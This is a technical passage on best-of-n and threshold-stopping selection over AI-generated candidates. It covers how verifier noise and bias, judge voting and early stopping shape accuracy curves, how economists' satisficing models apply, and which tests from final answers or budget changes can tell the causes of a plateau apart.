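| Human-safety tasks, level 2 | Arm too strong | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% |
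| Obstacle tasks, level 0 | Arm too strong | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% |
| Soda handover | Position noise | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% |
| Banana placement | Arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% |

In the banana task, the robot always finished, but the share of episodes with a safety violation rose from 40% to 80%. Someone who looked only at the overall average would conclude that more candidates helped slightly in every task.

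Per-task curves are noisy. The researchers ran each task ten times at each n, and successes in the soda task fell from five to one. If n made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in seven. The researchers also picked these examples after seeing the results, which favours tasks that did badly at large n by chance. With 18 runs per case, the human-safety tasks still declined, from 77% to 64%, but the pattern in the obstacle tasks was weaker. Reliably detecting a fall from 50% to 40% would take roughly 400 runs at each n. A developer with fewer runs could use half to find tasks that seem to decline and the other half to check them.

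The proxy score also needs careful interpretation in the human-safety and obstacle tasks. With the overly strong arm, the average proxy score in both groups fell as n rose from 30 to 75 candidates. The top score in any one pool can't fall as the pool grows, but the robot had reached different situations with different values of n, so the averages came from different pools.

For single-step tasks, one large pool per question gives the whole curve without any new runs. Rank N recorded candidates from the lowest score to the highest. If there are no ties, the candidate at rank r wins a random subset of n with probability

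(r − 1 choose n − 1)/(N choose n).

The expected quality of best-of-n is the sum of each candidate's true quality multiplied by this probability. For the six candidates in the first example, it is 69.2 with one candidate, 78.6 with three and 80 with six. Plotting this value alongside the best quality available for each question shows which questions have a selector loss that grows with n.

### Random noise and shared bias

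A selector's scoring errors can include random noise, which changes each time it scores the same candidate, and bias, which stays the same. Scoring each candidate k times and averaging the scores divides the variance of the noise by k but does not change the bias.

Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, noise and bias each have a variance of 0.5, and all three are independent and normal. With 100 candidates, best-of-n gains 1.77 standard deviations of quality when it uses one score per candidate and 2.01 when it uses the average of nine. Unlimited rescoring would raise the gain to 2.05, while a perfect selector would gain 2.51. The remaining gap of 0.46 is due to bias, which rescoring with the same selector can't remove.

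A set of unit tests usually gives the same result every time, so its errors are all bias. Consistent scores are therefore not evidence of accuracy. Using several judges can average out mistakes peculiar to one judge, but not mistakes they share. In the robot experiment, repeated scoring would probably have reduced the position noise, but the wrong arm strength would have distorted the verifier's scores every time.

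Iyengar compared nine judge calls with one. Each call went to a judge picked at random from eight language models, and an answer passed if most of the calls accepted it. The table shows why the extra calls helped on GPQA but not on MATH-500.

| Effect of nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | Multiplied by 1.05 | Multiplied by 0.75 |
| Acceptance of right answers | Multiplied by 1.03 | Multiplied by 1.07 |
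| Questions where the precision ceiling moved | Fell on 61% | Rose on 86% |
| Average precision ceiling | Unchanged, about 0.72 | From 0.57 to 0.64 |
| Change in accuracy, percentage points | −0.3 to +0.1 | +1.2, +3.3 and +4.8 with 4, 16 and 64 candidates |

Voting amplifies the majority view. A wrong answer that six of the eight judges accept passes a single call 75% of the time and a majority vote of nine calls 95% of the time. If only two judges accept it, those rates are 25% and 5%. Most of the judges accepted many of the wrong MATH-500 answers, so voting passed those answers more often than a single call did. On GPQA, the judges disagreed in ways that made voting more useful. For any question, more calls raise the precision ceiling only if they multiply the acceptance rate of right answers by a larger factor than that of wrong answers.

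Forecasts of the gain can be far off when they use average error rates. On GPQA with 64 candidates, a forecast that used the same judge error rates for every question predicted a gain of 10.0 points, about twice the actual 4.8. The judges' error rates varied with question difficulty. When Iyengar kept each question's own candidates and error rates together, the forecast was 4.6 points.

### Recording people's provisional choices

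Caplin and colleagues applied similar tests to people in *Search and Satisficing* (2011). They recorded students' provisional choices and paid each student for the option they had selected as of a randomly chosen moment. The main version of the experiment had 76 students and 1,066 choice problems.

If the students were evaluating options one at a time and keeping the best, each new selection should have been worth at least as much as the previous one. For almost 70% of the students, more than 90% of switches fitted this pattern. The researchers compared each student with simulated students who switched at random, and kept the 68 who clearly did better.

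They then estimated an aspiration level for each version of the task. In their model, a student holding a sum worth v stops with probability Φ(v − a), where a is the aspiration level in dollars and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They counted a student as having stopped only if a better sum remained on the screen, since a student who already held the best sum might have kept searching without finding a reason to switch. The estimates ranged from $6.36 for ten complicated sums to $15.54 for forty simple ones. A rule of continuing below the estimated level and stopping above it matched 78 to 90% of the decisions, depending on the version.

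The records also ruled out two rival explanations. One was that students searched for a fixed time. Students who found a high sum first stopped quickly, and those who switched most took much longer, but with a fixed search time both groups would have stopped at about the same time. The other was that students examined every sum but made arithmetic errors. Fitting the data for forty complicated sums required errors with a standard deviation of $7.25, although the average sum was worth only about $4. Even then, simulated students missed the best sum 44% of the time, compared with 81% for real students, and switched to worse sums more often than real students did.

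About half of the students tended to search from the top of the screen to the bottom, and they were less likely to find the best sum if it was further down. Its position had no statistically significant effect on whether the other students found it.

The students' reasons for choosing their aspiration levels are less clear. The levels were lower for complicated sums, as they should be if those sums take more effort to evaluate. But they were higher when there were more sums on the screen, whereas in the researchers' model, where evaluating each sum takes effort, the optimal level doesn't depend on the number of options. The model also implies that students should have lowered their levels over time, because later choices were less likely to count for payment. The researchers found little evidence that they did, and suggest that the students may have been following a rule of thumb.

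Recording the choices also changed how students behaved. They failed to choose the best sum 33.7% of the time in the plain task, averaged across its six versions, and 39.5% of the time with a two-minute limit. With both the limit and payment for provisional choices, the figure was 43.6%, probably because searching longer was less likely to increase their earnings.

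## What can be inferred from final choices alone

Without the candidates and scores, an outsider has only the returned answers to go on, and sometimes only a chart of their average quality.

### Extrapolating a bare curve

Accuracy measured up to n = 100 is almost no guide to accuracy at n = 50,000. Dorner and colleagues prove this for best-of-n on a single right/wrong question. For any verifier whose accuracy levels off below 100%, any budget n, and any margin, however small, there are two other verifiers whose accuracy stays within that margin of the first verifier's at every budget up to n. At larger budgets, the accuracy of one eventually falls to zero, while that of the other eventually reaches 100%.

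The proof changes only the ranking of a few top-scoring answers. Let δ be a small share of the wrong answers. Moving the top-scoring share δ of wrong answers above every right answer sends accuracy to zero as the number of candidates, n, grows. Accuracy goes to 100% instead if the right answers that already outscore all but that share of the wrong ones are moved above every wrong answer. Either change alters accuracy at n by at most nδ, so if δ is small enough, the change is undetectable up to any chosen budget. But a large enough pool will almost certainly contain a moved answer, and best-of-n will then select one.

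The earlier pass/fail example, where accuracy levels off at two thirds, shows how this could look. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 now gets a special top mark.

| Candidates | Top marks go to wrong answers | No top marks | Top marks go to right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| 100 | 66% | 67% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 67% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 25% | 67% | 88% |
| 50,000 | 0.4% | 67% | 99.8% |

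With a concave ROC curve, accuracy can't fall as n grows, but it could still rise to 100%. For piecewise-linear concave curves, Dorner and colleagues show that the error rate is (1 − p) times a weighted average of terms of the form xⁿ⁻¹, where p is the solve rate and each x is at most 1. A term with x = 1 never shrinks. A term with x = 0.9999 shrinks by only 1% over 100 candidates but almost vanishes by 50,000, so a reader can't distinguish the two from a chart that stops at 100.

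They prove a similar result for rejection sampling, where a stricter threshold raises the average number of draws. If the ROC curve is concave and accuracy is still rising at the largest budget tested, its eventual value could be anywhere from the last measured value to 100%. Their proof also implies that, with a concave ROC curve, accuracy stays constant once it has completely stopped rising. But no finite number of trials can distinguish a slope of exactly zero from a very small one.

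The speed of early improvement in accuracy is also a poor guide to later performance. In one simulated comparison, the verifier that improved accuracy faster at first soon stagnated, and the slower one overtook it.

Forecasting is possible with stronger assumptions, though it can be fragile. If the verifier is pass/fail and all questions are equally hard, the success rates with one and two candidates determine the ceiling. In the example, these rates are 9.0% and 16.8%, so the chance that a candidate passes is 2 − 16.8/9.0, or about 0.13, which puts the ceiling near two thirds. If measurement error changed the second rate to 15.8%, the estimated ceiling would fall to 37%, while a change to 17.8% would push it over 100%.

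### One curve with three possible causes

The cause of a plateau is as uncertain as whether it will last. Each system in the next table has a success rate of exactly (2/3)(1 − 0.865ⁿ).

| Cause of the plateau | Solve rate | How the system selects | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector error | 10% on every question | Picks at random among candidates that pass the example verifier | A better verifier |
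| Generator limit | 13.5% on two thirds of questions, zero on the rest | Always picks a right answer if there is one | A better generator |
| Early stopping | 10% on every question | Takes the first candidate above a threshold that 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones reach | A higher threshold |

The early stopper's scores are finely graded, and only right answers get the highest ones, so a higher threshold would help. Grading more final answers would measure the shared curve more precisely, but we still couldn't tell which system produced it.

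### Choices from different sets of options

Economists often vary the options and record what people choose from each set. Even if an observer could do this with a system, offering it any subset of six drafts, the choices would not distinguish a maximiser from a satisficer with a fixed threshold and a fixed search order.

To prove this, we can rank the six drafts with the acceptable ones first, in the order the system checks them, and the rest below them from most to least valuable, assuming no ties. If the offered set contains an acceptable draft, the system returns the earliest acceptable one, which is the highest-ranked in the set. If it contains none, the system checks every draft and returns the most valuable, which is again the highest-ranked. A maximiser using this ranking would make the same choice from every set. The reverse also holds, because any maximiser is equivalent to a satisficer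 whose threshold no option can reach.

The six drafts in the earlier example scored 52, 64, 81, 77, 93 and 60, and the threshold was 80, which gives the ranking 3, 5, 4, 2, 6, 1. An observer who sees the system return draft 3 when draft 5 was available can't tell whether it stopped at a score of 81 or gave draft 3 a higher score than draft 5. Early stopping in a fixed order therefore looks like selector error.

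*Decisions over Sequences* (2022) cites earlier work by Rubinstein for the equivalence between maximising and satisficing, and shows that it depends on treating the options as an unordered set. If the observer can see the order in which the options arrive, maximising is only a special case of satisficing.

### Random search orders

When the search order varies at random, a satisficer's choices vary too. Aguiar and colleagues work out what can be inferred from how often each option is chosen. They assume that the chooser has fixed values and a fixed threshold, and that the observer knows how often the chooser picks each option from each set. Without further assumptions, satisficing fits any data, because every option could be acceptable and the frequencies would then reflect only how often the chooser came across each one first.

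They therefore assume that every option has some chance of coming first in the search, and that no two options have the same value. Satisficing then has two testable consequences, and any data that meet both conditions are consistent with it:

- If the chooser picks an option only some of the time from one set, it must pick that option at least some of the time from every set that contains it.
- The choices must fit a consistent ranking, with no cycles.

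With the six drafts, the system would sometimes return draft 3 and sometimes draft 5 when both were available, but it would never return draft 4 when either was available. From these choices, an observer could infer that drafts 3 and 5 are acceptable and that the others rank below them in the order 4, 2, 6, 1. The observer could also estimate how often the search reaches draft 3 before draft 5, but could not tell that draft 5 scores higher, because score differences above the threshold don't affect which draft is returned.

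Identifying the acceptable drafts from final choices alone requires a lot of data. Choices from every pair and triple would be enough. For six drafts, that means 35 sets, each offered many times. With fewer sets, an unacceptable draft might look acceptable because the observer never offered it alongside a better one.

Aguiar and colleagues point out that a maximiser that considers every option, is indifferent among the top ones, and breaks ties at random would make the same choices as a satisficer. Even complete choice data therefore can't rule out this kind of maximiser. Best-of-n with a pass/fail verifier chooses this way, which is why its answers match those of threshold stopping.

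A stricter version of their model assumes that the search order has the same distribution for every set of options. Adding an option then can't increase another option's share, and the amount by which it lowers that share can't grow as the set gets larger. In one of their examples, the chooser picks option a 20% of the time from {a, b}, 19% from {a, b, c}, 19% from {a, b, d} and 17% from all four. Adding c to {a, b} lowers a's share by one percentage point, but adding it to {a, b, d} lowers a's share by two, so the data contradict this version of the model.

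Maximisers whose preferences vary at random also obey this rule. If some options might never come first in the search, the rule is the only testable consequence of satisficing, so final choices alone cannot distinguish satisficing from maximising with random preferences.

### The effect of scoring noise

Scoring noise can make these tests uninformative. Suppose the system rescores every draft on each run, adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10. Draft 2, with an average score of 64, would then outscore draft 4, with an average of 77, about 18% of the time. Normal noise has no upper limit, so every draft has some chance of winning in every set. Both of Aguiar and colleagues' conditions then hold automatically, and an observer would conclude that all six drafts are acceptable. A maximiser with noisy scores would pass the test for the same reason. With few trials, the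 rarest wins might never occur, so the result could also depend on the number of trials.

Kashaev and Aguiar (2021), in *A Random Attention and Utility Model*, model choosers whose preferences vary at random and who may consider only some of the options. They assume that the distribution of preferences doesn't depend on the set on offer, and that adding options to the set never makes a chooser more likely to consider a particular group of options. Either assumption alone fits any data, but some data contradict the two together. Their model includes satisficing with random values and a random search order as a special case, along with several other theories of limited attention, so a good fit doesn't identify satisficing. *Satisficing Equilibrium* (2024) similarly concludes that choice data can't establish why a chooser falls short of the best option.

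Noise can also hide the reason for a threshold. In *Feasible Search Behavior*, Sato and Shirakawa (2024) study Weitzman's costly search problem when inspecting an option reveals only partial information about its value. Suppose an answer is worth 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and each inspection costs 0.02. If inspection reveals the exact value, the best threshold is an expected value of 0.80. If inspection reveals nothing, it is 0.08, and partial information can put it anywhere in between. A system that accepts unpromising answers could therefore have a low aspiration level, high search costs or uninformative scores. Sato and Shirakawa warn that estimates of search costs depend heavily on the usual assumption that inspection reveals exact values.

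### Hidden options

A customer of a commercial service usually can't see the options. In *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved*, Epstein and Patel (2024) study what can be inferred from the overall shares of choices when members of a population follow different decision rules and choose from different, unseen sets. For each rule, the analyst lists every option that the rule could pick from at least one possible set.

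If the analyst knows nothing more about the sets, a mix of rules fits the data if and only if, for every group of options, the share of choices in that group is at least the share of choosers whose rule can only pick from it.

Final choices alone are sometimes consistent with any mix of selection rules. This happens when the set might have contained only the chosen option, whichever option that was, because every rule would then have chosen it. It would happen in best-of-n if the generator might have written the same answer every time, and that answer could have been any possible one.

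Epstein and Patel also apply their method to satisficers who share the same options and value them the same way, but whose thresholds and search orders are unknown. Suppose many systems choose among three answers worth 60, 80 and 90, and each system's threshold is one of those values. If 20% return the worst answer, 30% the middle one and 50% the best, the data imply the following limits.

| Threshold | Share of systems, search orders unknown | Share of systems, all search orders equally likely |
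|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% to 100% | 60% |
| 80 | 0% to 80% | 20% |
| 90 | 0% to 50% | 20% |

A system with a threshold of 90 can return only the best answer, so at most half of the systems have that threshold. But every system might have a threshold of 60, if half of them happened to evaluate the best answer first. When the search orders are unknown, the choices therefore limit how many systems can have high thresholds, but not how many can have low ones. If we knew how often each order occurs, we could calculate all three shares. The calculation also assumes that every system measures the answers' values correctly, so it doesn't account for selector error.

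### Raising the budget with the candidates held fixed

An observer who controls the budget can run a sharper test if the stream of candidates can be held fixed. A run with budget n then starts with the same m candidates as a run with budget m and adds n − m new ones. The observer checks whether the final answer changes, and doesn't need to grade it.

Take a best-of-n system whose scores have no ties and stay the same between runs. If the candidates are independent draws from one generator, each of the n is equally likely to have the top score. With probability m/n, the top scorer is among the first m. It then also won the smaller run, so the answer stays the same. Otherwise the answer changes, so

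chance of a change = 1 − m/n.

This is one half when the budget doubles and nine tenths when it grows tenfold. The derivation doesn't use true quality, so the result holds even if the selector assigns scores at random or ranks wrong answers above right ones.

One test for threshold stopping compares what the searcher would return at different points in the search, much like Caplin and colleagues' recording of provisional choices. A threshold stopper never changes its answer once it has accepted one. If each candidate is acceptable with probability s, the answer can change after m candidates only if none of them was acceptable, which has probability (1 − s)ᵐ. With s = 0.1, this probability is 35% at m = 10 but only 0.5% at m = 50, so the test works best when m is well into the plateau.

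Suppose an observer doubles the budget from 50 to 100 samples on each of 100 questions. Best-of-n should change about 50 answers, and in 95% of such experiments the number would be between 40 and 60. The table gives three possible results.

| Answers that changed | 95% interval for the true rate | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 47 of 100 | 38% to 57% | Fits best-of-n |
| 20 of 100 | 13% to 29% | Fits neither rule in its simple form |
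| 3 of 100 | 1% to 8% | Fits threshold stopping |

A threshold stopper could produce a result of 20 if no candidate meets its threshold on 40% of the questions and it returns the best one seen. It behaves like best-of-n on those questions, and half of its answers to them change.

Grading the answers before and after can also distinguish a generator limit from selector error. The next table shows the test applied to the three systems with identical success curves, assuming that the system with selector error breaks ties using a fixed random number for each candidate.

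| Cause of the plateau | Answers that change, per 100 questions | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector error | 50 | 11 | 11 |
| Generator limit | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Early stopping | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three systems are right about two thirds of the time at both budgets. With selector error, however, the gains and losses cancel out. If a maximiser replaces a right answer with a wrong one, its selector must have ranked the wrong one higher. Finding no such changes is weaker evidence that the selector is accurate, because it could miss the right answers at both budgets.

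### When the budget test fails

The test is unreliable if scores are tied or coarse. With the example verifier, about 13 or 14 of 100 candidates pass and share the top score. If best-of-n picks the earliest of these, doubling the budget from 50 to 100 almost never changes the answer. If it picks one at random on each run, the answer changes about 92% of the time. If it picks the latest, the answer almost always changes. Depending on how it breaks ties, a maximiser can therefore produce nearly any result on this test, including that of a threshold stopper.

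Duplicate candidates can also make a maximiser look like a threshold stopper. If a generator has thirteen equally common answers, 50 candidates will include the highest-scoring one about 98% of the time, and drawing more candidates then can't change the final answer. Large majority votes have the same problem.

The derivation assumes that every ordering of the candidates is equally likely. Independent draws from one generator meet this condition, but successive revisions of earlier attempts may not. When the budget doubles, more than half of the answers will change if later candidates tend to score higher, and fewer than half if they tend to score lower.

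A service may also have a hidden limit on how many candidates it draws. If it never draws more than 32, raising the budget from 50 to 100 changes nothing, even if it always returns the highest-scoring candidate. Testing smaller budgets can reveal the limit. Going from 8 to 16 would change half of this service's answers, while raising the budget beyond 32 would change none. If a service instead stopped at the first candidate to pass a threshold, the changes would fade out gradually, and sooner on questions where acceptable answers are common.

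The most basic problem is that many customers may have no way to hold the stream of candidates fixed. If every run draws new candidates, open-ended answers will nearly always differ, whichever selection rule the system uses. Customers can check for this by running the system twice with the same budget. If the candidates, scores and any random tie-breaking are fixed, none of the answers should change.

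### Causes that remain inseparable

Some pairs of causes can't be told apart from final answers, even when the observer can raise the budget and hold the stream fixed.

| Pair | Why the final answers agree | What could separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping at the first full mark, and best-of-n that takes the earliest of the tied candidates | Both return the same candidate whenever one gets full marks | The number of draws |
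| Threshold stopping, and best-of-n with a hidden cap below the budgets tested | Neither answer changes | Smaller budgets |
| Threshold stopping, and best-of-n with a generator that repeats itself | The final answer has already appeared | Runs with a single candidate |
| A fixed aspiration level, and a threshold based on search cost | Both can have the same threshold | A change in the cost per draw |
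| A generator that never produces a right answer, and a selector that never picks one | Every final answer is wrong | Runs with a single candidate |

Single-candidate runs measure the generator alone, because the selector has nothing to choose from. If 10 of 200 such runs on a question are right, the solve rate is about 5%, and a pool of 100 candidates would contain a right answer over 99% of the time. If the system kept returning wrong answers at that budget, the generator would not be the cause, provided that the system really drew all 100. If all 200 runs fail, the solve rate could still be as high as 1.5%. A pool of 100 would then contain a right answer 78% of the time, so the observer still couldn't tell whether the generator or the selector was at fault.
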